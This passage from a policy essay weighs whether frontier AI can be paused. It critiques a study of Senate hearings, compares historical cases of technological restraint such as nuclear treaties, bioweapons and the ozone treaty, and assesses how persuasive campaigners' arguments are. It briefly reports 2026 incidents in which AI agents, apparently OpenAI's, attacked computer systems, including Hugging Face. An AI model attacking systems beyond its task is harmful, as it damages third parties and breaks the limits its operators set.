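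Leach also says that neither Blumenthal nor Sam Altman, who testified at the first hearing, was willing to consider regulation that would slow the technology or limit the companies' power. That claim is too strong, because Altman had asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing system. A regulator could delay a model by refusing it a license. Blumenthal had given up on a pause, but he still wanted restraints on AI and turned to a measure he thought Congress could carry out. The comparison with a gold rush supports this reading, since lawmakers usually respond to lawlessness with regulation.

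Leach also sees a contradiction in industry witnesses who call AI inevitable and yet so fragile that strict rules would stifle it. The two positions can be consistent, because someone may believe that AI will certainly arrive somewhere and also that American companies could easily lose their lead in it. This combines the inevitability claim with the race claim. Dally made both kinds of argument when he told the senators to balance security concerns "against preserving the U.S. lead."

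The nationalist theme took several forms, only some of which were arguments against regulation. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned against adopting rules like China's and contrasted them with America's traditional reliance on markets. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy, concerns that could just as well lead to more rules.

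How far the industry persuaded the senators is much less certain than what the senators said. Leach argues that senators took up ideas that industry witnesses had laid out, but Booker can't have got the genie metaphor from Dally, because Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally did not testify until the third. Booker might have heard it from other people in the industry or just used a common expression. To show influence, a researcher would need to know what senators believed before the hearings.

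The witnesses were also more varied than Leach suggests in saying they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry." In the text of the paper, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper's list has 21 names. Leach classes eight of those simply as members of the technology industry. Five more have current or past ties to it, including Bengio, who wanted a pause, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the hearing for insiders. The other eight came from universities, the news media and a state government.

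One person chose and sorted the study's passages, and no second coder checked those judgments. The paper also doesn't count how often each idea appeared or was disputed. All the senators quoted are Democrats, who held the majority at the time. Senators at a hearing are also speaking to voters and donors, and one who says that a pause won't happen may believe it or may want a polite way to decline. The study is good evidence that the inevitability claim was part of how some influential senators discussed AI in 2023, but it can't show that the claim changed a vote.

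Republicans now control the Senate, and at least one prominent opponent of regulation, Ted Cruz of Texas, argues differently from Blumenthal, who had doubted that a pause could happen. When Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race," he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations," according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). His objection assumes that Congress can restrain AI companies, but that doing so would be a mistake.

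## Past cases of technological restraint and how well they fit AI

Blumenthal did not expect anyone to pause AI. People who want a pause often answer such predictions with a list of technologies that governments or scientists have already held back. *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely in The Guardian, has a typical list, which includes early genetic engineering, human cloning, nuclear and biological weapons, blinding lasers, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Lovely spends only a sentence or two on most of them. Readers need to know who gave up what, whether anyone cheated, and which attempts failed to judge whether these cases are good precedents for AI.

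### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. A United Nations authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and would send inspectors into every country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which alone had atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

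Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb and might have refused any plan. But the Americans were asking him to stop work and admit inspectors while they kept their bombs, and they tested two more that July. Amodei's proposal has a similar weakness, since the democracies would slow down only as far as their lead allowed.

A narrower agreement succeeded 17 years later. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with almost twice its predicted power, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Talks on ending tests began the next year but stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain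 wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least seven.

In November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors, while they were still arguing over a test ban. The pause lasted almost three years, though none of them was firmly committed to it. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound, and France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks. So a voluntary pause between rivals can last much longer than the six months that the 2023 open letter on AI requested, but it can also end almost without warning.

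In 1963 the nuclear test-ban negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so they left those tests legal. They banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect the other's tests. They agreed on this narrower treaty in ten days, after eight years of talks.

Fallout then declined, although France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The arms race continued with underground tests, and the United States carried out 385 weapons tests in the decade from 1963, up from 268 in the decade before. The United Nations estimates that 75 percent of all Cold War tests were underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons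 by making tests much more expensive. The superpowers had given up the tests that were easiest to detect and to replace. A treaty that banned only the largest AI training runs might have the same flaw if developers could make equally dangerous progress in other ways.

### Kennedy's forecast and today's nine nuclear states

Campaigners like to compare the number of nuclear states today with a forecast from March 1963. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that the four nuclear powers might become 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, there are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India,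 Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

The difference is large, but Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a test ban. A partial ban followed within months, so nobody knows whether he would have been right without one. He was also arguing for a treaty, which gave him a reason to emphasize the danger, and 25 was the top of his range.

Governments that began pursuing nuclear weapons and then stopped are stronger evidence of restraint. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

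The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology. International inspectors check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants to weapons. At first, they mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq hid a weapons program from them until after its defeat in 1991. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections, though not every country has accepted them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

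The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one reason more countries didn't build the bomb. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for their own, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The treaty also placed much heavier demands on countries without the bomb than on those that had it. A similar agreement on AI might stop other countries from building frontier systems while the United States and China kept racing.

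Nuclear restraint has lasted half a century, but it may not continue, because the agreements behind it are weakening. The world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, less than a fifth of the 1986 peak, but SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February. In May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in deadlock over Iran, after failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). In November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged officials to consider leaving the treaty, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (刁 and 沙达提, 2026, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*).

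### Gas, germs and lasers

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, Germany, France, Russia and other powers promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. They set up no inspections or penalties. The American delegate refused to sign, arguing among other things that nobody had yet developed such a shell and that gas might be no crueler than other weapons.

In April 1915 the German army opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine near Ypres, Belgium, and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that the cylinders were not shells. Britain released gas from cylinders that September, and both sides later fired gas shells too. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war.

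Governments tried again in 1925 with a ban on using chemical and biological weapons. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, largely because each feared retaliation. A 1993 treaty banned possession of chemical weapons and added inspections. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023, though Syria had continued to use chemical weapons after joining the treaty.

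President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, after advisers told him that such weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned its members from developing, making or stockpiling them, but it did not provide for inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, signed it, and secretly expanded its own program. Its new organization, Biopreparat, ran weapons laboratories disguised as civilian ones, and the whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who defected later, recalled that he and his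 colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for an AI treaty. The Soviet Union was able to cheat on a huge scale for almost two decades, partly because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Inspections might have made cheating harder, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add them, and the convention still has none.

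In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made wide use of them. A Chinese company offered one for sale that year, and the Pentagon had been developing its own. The ban has no inspections and permits lasers that measure distances or dazzle people temporarily. No army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers on a large scale with the banned lasers. Governments did ban this weapon before a disaster, but they gave up little, because armies had many other ways to disable a soldier.

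### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which initially required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed to this before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, and moved to a complete phase-out as the evidence improved.

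DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it expected that it could sell substitutes. Wealthy countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement. This addressed the problem described in the replacement claim by making it harder for a country to profit from taking over production that others had given up. Every country eventually joined.

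Governments report how much ozone-depleting gas their countries produce and trade, and scientists independently measure the gases in the air. In 2018 those measurements showed that someone was making a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Production of the most harmful gases has almost ended, but scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone to recover fully until about 2066, so Lovely's claim that the Montreal Protocol "fixed the ozone layer" is premature.

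### Biologists who held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but they worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and cause cancer.

The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the expected risk rose. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Scientists appear to have complied with the moratorium, although nobody inspected their laboratories. They depended on colleagues, journals and public funders who knew what work they were doing. The later rules were harder to follow. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco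 trying to clone a rat's insulin gene used a DNA carrier that officials had not yet certified.

The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and officials began relaxing the rules in 1978, after the feared accidents had failed to occur. The moratorium closely resembles the pause that the 2023 letter asked of AI labs. But the biologists paused their work before they had an industry to protect. Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976.

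Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. After Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a baby. The United States has no such federal law, yet nobody has credibly reported a human clone there or anywhere else. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and few parents want a clone, so the laws banned something few people were tempted to do.

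Editing the genes of embryos has more obvious uses, such as preventing inherited disease, and the children would pass the changes on to their descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Most experts opposed such work, but nobody stopped him in time. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist has publicly announced an edited baby since. China punished him even though no treaty required it to, which supports Grace's view that countries can restrain a technology separately. But by 2025 American startups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

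### Comparing the cases with AI

The ratings in this table are rough judgments about what people knew or expected at the time. Commercial value covers only what the rules made people give up, not uses that stayed legal.

| Case | Result | Commercial value | Military advantage | Capable actors | Detection | Danger visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Failed in 1915 | Low | Uncertain | Several industrial powers | Use easy, preparation hard | No |
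| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Never took effect | Uncertain | Very high | One, soon more | Hard without inspectors | Yes |
| Test ban, 1963 | Held among its main parties; arms race continued underground | Low | Moderate | Four nuclear powers | Easy above ground | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mostly held; nine nuclear states | Low | Very high | Dozens of states in time | Moderate | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules | Low at first | Low | A limited number of labs | Hard | No |
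| Biological weapons, 1972 | US program ended; Soviet program grew | Low | Uncertain | Many states | Hard | Partly |
| CFCs, 1987 | Succeeded, with some cheating | High | None | Dozens of companies | Fairly easy | Partly |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | Has held so far | Low | None | Many labs | Hard | From animals |
| Embryo editing | One known violator | Uncertain | Low | Many labs | Hard | Partly |
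| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Has held so far | Low | Modest | Several states | Preparation hard | Partly |
| **Frontier AI** | Undecided | Very high | Possibly very high | A handful of companies, later more | Large training runs fairly easy, other work hard | Incidents, but no catastrophe |

CFCs come closest to AI in commercial value. They were important to several industries, but manufacturers could replace them with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models. Lovely points out that slowing future systems would still allow companies to sell existing ones and develop specialized AI for medicine. Companies would therefore give up less, but investors have paid for much more than existing systems and specialized AI.

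The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the closest cases to AI in terms of military advantage, because nuclear weapons could decide a war. The Baruch Plan failed, and the strongest powers kept their nuclear weapons under the treaty. Governments have never jointly given up a weapon that important while they were competing to build it.

The 1963 test ban is the best match for AI in the number of capable actors. Three governments negotiated it, and a handful of companies in two countries now build the most capable AI. If methods keep getting cheaper, AI will have dozens of possible builders, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty will become the closer match.

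How easily AI development can be detected depends on the activity. A large training run is somewhat like enriching uranium, since both need large facilities and specialized equipment. Improving a model with a modest number of chips is more like biological weapons research, which the Soviet Union hid for years.

The AI pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 resembled the DNA moratorium, because in both cases scientists were worried about accidents that had not happened. After the incidents of 2026, the situation is closer to 1987, when governments had alarming measurements of the ozone layer but the worst harm was still a forecast. An ozone hole is easier to explain to voters than AI agents that attack a computer system and do little damage.

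No case matches AI on all five features. CFCs made a lot of money but offered no military advantage, and nuclear weapons had no private customers. With AI, the companies that expect profits and the officials who want a military advantage can support each other against a slowdown.

Restraint might also have to be more complete to succeed with AI. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, observes that the danger of most past technologies grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, but a single powerful AI system might threaten everyone. Cutting the number of nuclear states from ten to four would be a major success, but the same cut in the number of AI developers in the earlier example would lower the chance that somebody builds the dangerous system only from 97 to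 76 percent.

### What one success can prove

The Montreal Protocol disproves the claim that people can never restrain a technology, but it doesn't show that restraint of AI is likely. Attempts at restraint could still usually fail. Most serious skeptics also make a narrower claim than "never." Amodei's January argument was about the simplicity of AI, the money in it and the difficulty of enforcing a halt, and the ban on blinding lasers doesn't address any of those points.

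A relevant precedent should still change people's estimates somewhat. Suppose a voter sees a 10 percent chance that rival powers could agree to serious limits on AI. She then learns about the test ban and decides that such a treaty is twice as likely in a world where rivals could agree to limit AI as in one where they couldn't. Her odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a chance of about 18 percent. Her estimate should stay at 10 percent if she thinks the test ban has nothing in common with AI, or if she already knew about the ban, since she would be counting it twice.

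Past failures of restraint also support only limited conclusions. The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason to be less confident in a treaty without inspectors, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty that has them. The use of gas at Ypres in 1915 did not show that chemical weapons could never be restrained, since armies mostly refrained from using them in battle during the Second World War.

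Precedents are more useful for designing an agreement than for predicting whether governments will reach one. The test ban negotiators got a treaty by leaving out the kinds of tests they couldn't verify, which allowed most testing to continue. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade with those that did. An AI proposal with similar trade restrictions follows the Montreal precedent more closely than one that only cites it.

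### Whether the examples are a fair sample

Campaigners and researchers can both make restraint look common by collecting only the successes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that its researchers look for cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them, then choose promising examples to study. This is a sensible way to find cases of restraint, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds. Maas has assembled about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study. Even if all of them were genuine, the success rate would be 80 percent if there had been 200 attempts at restraint, but 1 percent if there had been 16,000.

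AI Impacts wants to know under what circumstances restraint works. Answering that requires comparing successes with failures, though it doesn't require a success rate. If public protest preceded every success on a list but also most failures, it would explain little about why restraint worked.

AI Impacts has looked most closely at cases other than the ones campaigners cite most. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It includes CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

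The three cases investigated involved a lot of money. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at about a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Safety rules multiplied the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States by ten, and with fewer new plants, builders had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards had little reason to allow it, because people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

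AI Impacts itself raises the strongest doubt about these cases, which is that society would have gained a great deal from the restrained technologies, but it is unclear that any particular company would have. Pfizer, for example, might have earned little extra by selling its vaccine a month or two earlier. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would give them more reason to resist limits. It also finds that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. The editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI is far past the stage when a taboo among researchers could hold it back.

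Maas answers the charge that such cases are selectively chosen differently, arguing that people's memories are biased against restraint. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. Few have heard that the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons. When people do hear of such a case, they may assume that the technology would never have worked.

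Sometimes they are right to assume so. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but batteries also stored too little energy for long trips. Other cases on his list were accidents. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, and a Soviet committee canceled an early computer network. These cases show that a useful technology can arrive late, which counts against strict determinism, but they are weak evidence that people can hold one back on purpose. Maas acknowledges that only a few of the cases seem to reflect treaties, public pressure or real concern about risks.

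He is also cautious about AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The first two are still absent or weaker, since companies sell each new model and several compete to build the next. But the public has become much warier of AI, as the 2026 polls show.

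A fairer sample would include attempts at restraint whether or not they succeeded. The three declarations against particular weapons issued at the Hague conference of 1899 are a very small sample of this kind. The ban on gas shells failed in the First World War. The ban on dropping explosives from balloons lasted five years, and most of the great powers declined to renew it in 1907, when aircraft were becoming practical. The third declaration banned bullets that expand inside the body, and armies have mostly obeyed it, perhaps because ordinary bullets served them nearly as well.

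## Replies to the claims and whether they persuade

Campaigners who want to slow AI down have five common replies to people who say it can't be done. They say that restraint has worked before, that nobody wins a race to build uncontrollable AI, that those who call AI inevitable profit from saying so, that most people already want it slowed, and that each side will stop if the other does. These replies address different claims, and one that restores people's belief that countries can carry out a pause (collective efficacy) may not strengthen their belief that a pause would help.

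Researchers have hardly tested whether replies to these claims persuade people. In its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British research group Social Change Lab wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilize people around AI governance. Most tests since then have compared descriptions of the danger, so the best evidence on the replies comes from research on other subjects, especially climate change.

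A campaigner also has to decide whether to mention the claim at all, because people tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to move away from stories about inevitable harms. But *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) found, in three experiments with 1,718 people, that those who read a correction of an unfamiliar false claim did not believe the claim more a week later than people who had never heard it. Those claims were plainly false, though. A forecast about China is harder to refute, and a weak reply could leave a listener remembering only the forecast. Still, many Americans have already heard it from their president, and a campaigner who avoids the subject leaves his version unanswered.

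### Restraint has worked before

In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk from April 2025, Center for Humane Technology cofounder Tristan Harris distinguished between calling a change of course impossible and calling it difficult. He said that people who believe the current course is inevitable become fatalistic, which makes the belief self-fulfilling, while people who believe change is difficult can still look for another path. As precedents, he cited the nuclear test ban, limits on editing human embryos, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone, though he admitted that AI is much harder. Garrison Lovely made the same argument in a 2025 Guardian article, with a longer list of precedents.

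This reply addresses the claim that AI is inevitable and is meant to restore collective efficacy. It does little for response efficacy, since someone can accept that governments phased out CFCs and still doubt that pausing AI would make anyone safer. Harris also asked whether the laws of physics would push AI into society if no one wanted it. They wouldn't, but people who call AI inevitable usually mean that somebody will always want it enough to build it.

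Weak examples give opponents an easy rebuttal. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists the Biological Weapons Convention among past successes and gives how many members the treaty has, but leaves out the huge Soviet program that violated it. A skeptic who knows about that program may dismiss the whole list. Harris's claim that the United States and China coordinated to prevent embryo editing is also weak, because China used its own law to punish the scientist who edited embryos.

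PauseAI also suggests that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough at first because China seems "pretty far behind." That argument is out of date now that the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public models by about three months. PauseAI claims on the same page that few AI companies could lobby against a pause, which is hard to believe after the super PACs of 2025.

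Campaigners might persuade more people by raising such problems themselves. In a 1999 review of experiments, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise an objection and answer it are more persuasive than messages that ignore objections. Messages that raise an objection without answering it are the least persuasive of the three. A campaigner who mentions Soviet cheating should therefore also explain what inspectors might have caught.

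The closest test of the precedent reply is in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), in which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group read about successful collective action, including the effort to restore the ozone layer. The largest increase in support for climate policy was only 2.6 percent, and it came from a different intervention, writing a letter to someone in a future generation. None of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

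Good news can also make people complacent. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Hornsey and Fielding gave 431 people optimistic, pessimistic or neutral messages about carbon emissions. The optimistic message did not increase people's sense of efficacy, and it made them feel less at risk and less motivated to act than the pessimistic one did. But it described progress on carbon emissions themselves. Citing the 1963 nuclear test ban doesn't suggest that AI is getting safer, so it may reduce concern less.

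### Nobody wins the race

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that "An AGI race is a suicide race." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the same reply in the title of their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, under *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they write that stopping the race is realistic if world leaders come to believe that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They add that some countries might go ahead anyway, so a treaty would need monitoring and enforcement.

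This reply to the race claim is that winning would not be worth it. It mainly changes a listener's priorities, but it can also raise collective efficacy, because a government that expects to lose control of its own AI has little reason to cheat on an agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, apply similar reasoning to governments and conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each.

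People who think the winner would probably stay in control will still want to win. Others may accept the reply but see no way to stop the race, and end up more frightened. According to the theory of fear appeals, that combination of fear and seeing no way to act leads to avoidance. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about enforcement, which a slogan leaves out, is therefore an important part of the reply.

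Warnings about extinction also seem to mobilize people poorly. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. Social Change Lab got a similar result in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. On its index of how well harms mobilized people, environmental harms scored 100 and human extinction scored 14. Both tests compared subjects of concern, so they can't show whether "nobody wins" persuades a person who has just heard that China will win.

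A real incident may make the danger more believable. In its first round of focus groups in 2026, Engagious quoted warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, it replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, and many participants were horrified. But there was no control group, and the script changed in other ways between rounds.

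Two randomized experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, came closer to testing this reply. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and most concluded that nobody should have it. In the other, they imagined being a president who had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed participants' attitudes to international cooperation. With about 20 people per group, the experiments could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a short message. Participants also strongly supported cooperation to begin with, so their support had little room to rise.

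### People who call AI inevitable profit from it

On Substack, emilykbest proposes calling people who say mass AI adoption is inevitable "inevitablists," because they are promoting a belief that enriches them. The writer notes that people building a product profit greatly from convincing the world that nothing can stop it.

Pointing out that executives have a motive to call AI unstoppable can restore a voter's belief that the risk can be reduced, but only by discrediting the claim. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that governments could carry out a pause, then lowers her estimate to 20 percent after hearing an executive call AI unstoppable. If she learns that he would have said so whether or not it was true, she should go back to 40 percent, because his statement is not evidence. She has no reason to go higher, because a person with a motive to exaggerate can still be right.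 Senator Blumenthal, who was not selling AI, also didn't expect a pause.

Attacks on motives still persuade people. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes and colleagues, 2018), 638 students and other adults read scientific claims paired with criticism. Attacks on the scientist could lower people's opinion of a claim as much as attacks on its evidence, and alleging a conflict of interest worked about as well as alleging fraud. Attacking motives should therefore work against true claims as well as false ones.

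Suspicion of motives also works against people who warn about AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. When 1,134 AI insiders asked the government in July 2026 for a way to slow AI down, critics suspected self-interest and said the labs could just stop. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called the charge of self-interest unproven and quoted Leo Gao, an OpenAI safety researcher, who said that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Whatever the signers' motives, a lab that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue.

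Evidence about the claim itself is a better answer. Some people suspect that AI companies invented extinction risk to promote their products. PauseAI's *FAQ* answers that researchers such as Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had been warning about it since the early 2000s, while most AI companies said nothing about it until May 2023. PauseAI admits that Altman is an awkward exception, since he wrote about the risk in 2015, before founding OpenAI. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes global limits that would keep AI's general capability at about the human level. That shows a listener who distrusts the companies what governments might do instead.

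### Most people already want AI slowed

PauseAI tells potential supporters that almost 70 percent of the public wants a pause and more than 60 percent wants a treaty banning AGI. ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain and the United States, uses the same approach with lawmakers. It has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures, so a hesitant member can see she would not be alone. It also publishes instructions for writing to legislators, which may increase readers' self-efficacy.

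This can correct the belief that few other people care, which matters for collective efficacy within a country. It doesn't answer the three claims, because Chinese labs can carry on regardless of what American voters want.

Campaigners can easily overstate public support for a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, and 17 percent preferred no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. Saying that most voters want a ban is therefore badly misleading without adding that the alternative was no regulation. Poll majorities may also include few people who will act. According to a PauseAI (2026) press release, the largest protest ever held specifically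 about AI, in London that February, drew a little more than 300 people.

Correcting people's misjudgments of how many others agree with them can have large effects. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) surveyed 500 married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands had much say in whether their wives worked. Most of the men privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Several months later, 16 percent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

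Telling people what others think about climate change has had mixed results. In Mildenberger and Tingley's experiments, people became more supportive of climate policy after learning what others thought. But in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2025) told people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, with little effect. The clearest change was a rise of 0.05 standard deviations in willingness to voice an opinion, which is too small to distinguish confidently from zero. In the 63-country tournament, correcting people's misjudgments of public concern did no more for policy support than the letter to a future generation.

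Other people's disapproval may have been the main thing stopping the Saudi husbands. Once they learned that their neighbors did not disapprove, they could act on their own. An American who learns that most voters want AI slowed still has to worry about Congress and China, so the effect on AI is likely to be closer to the small climate results. Campaigners also need to establish that Americans underestimate support for slowing AI, because a correction can't help people whose guesses are already accurate.

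### We will stop if they stop

On July 11, 2026, protesters from the group Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. They wanted the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but the elegance of this demand won him over. According to the group, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would make such a commitment.

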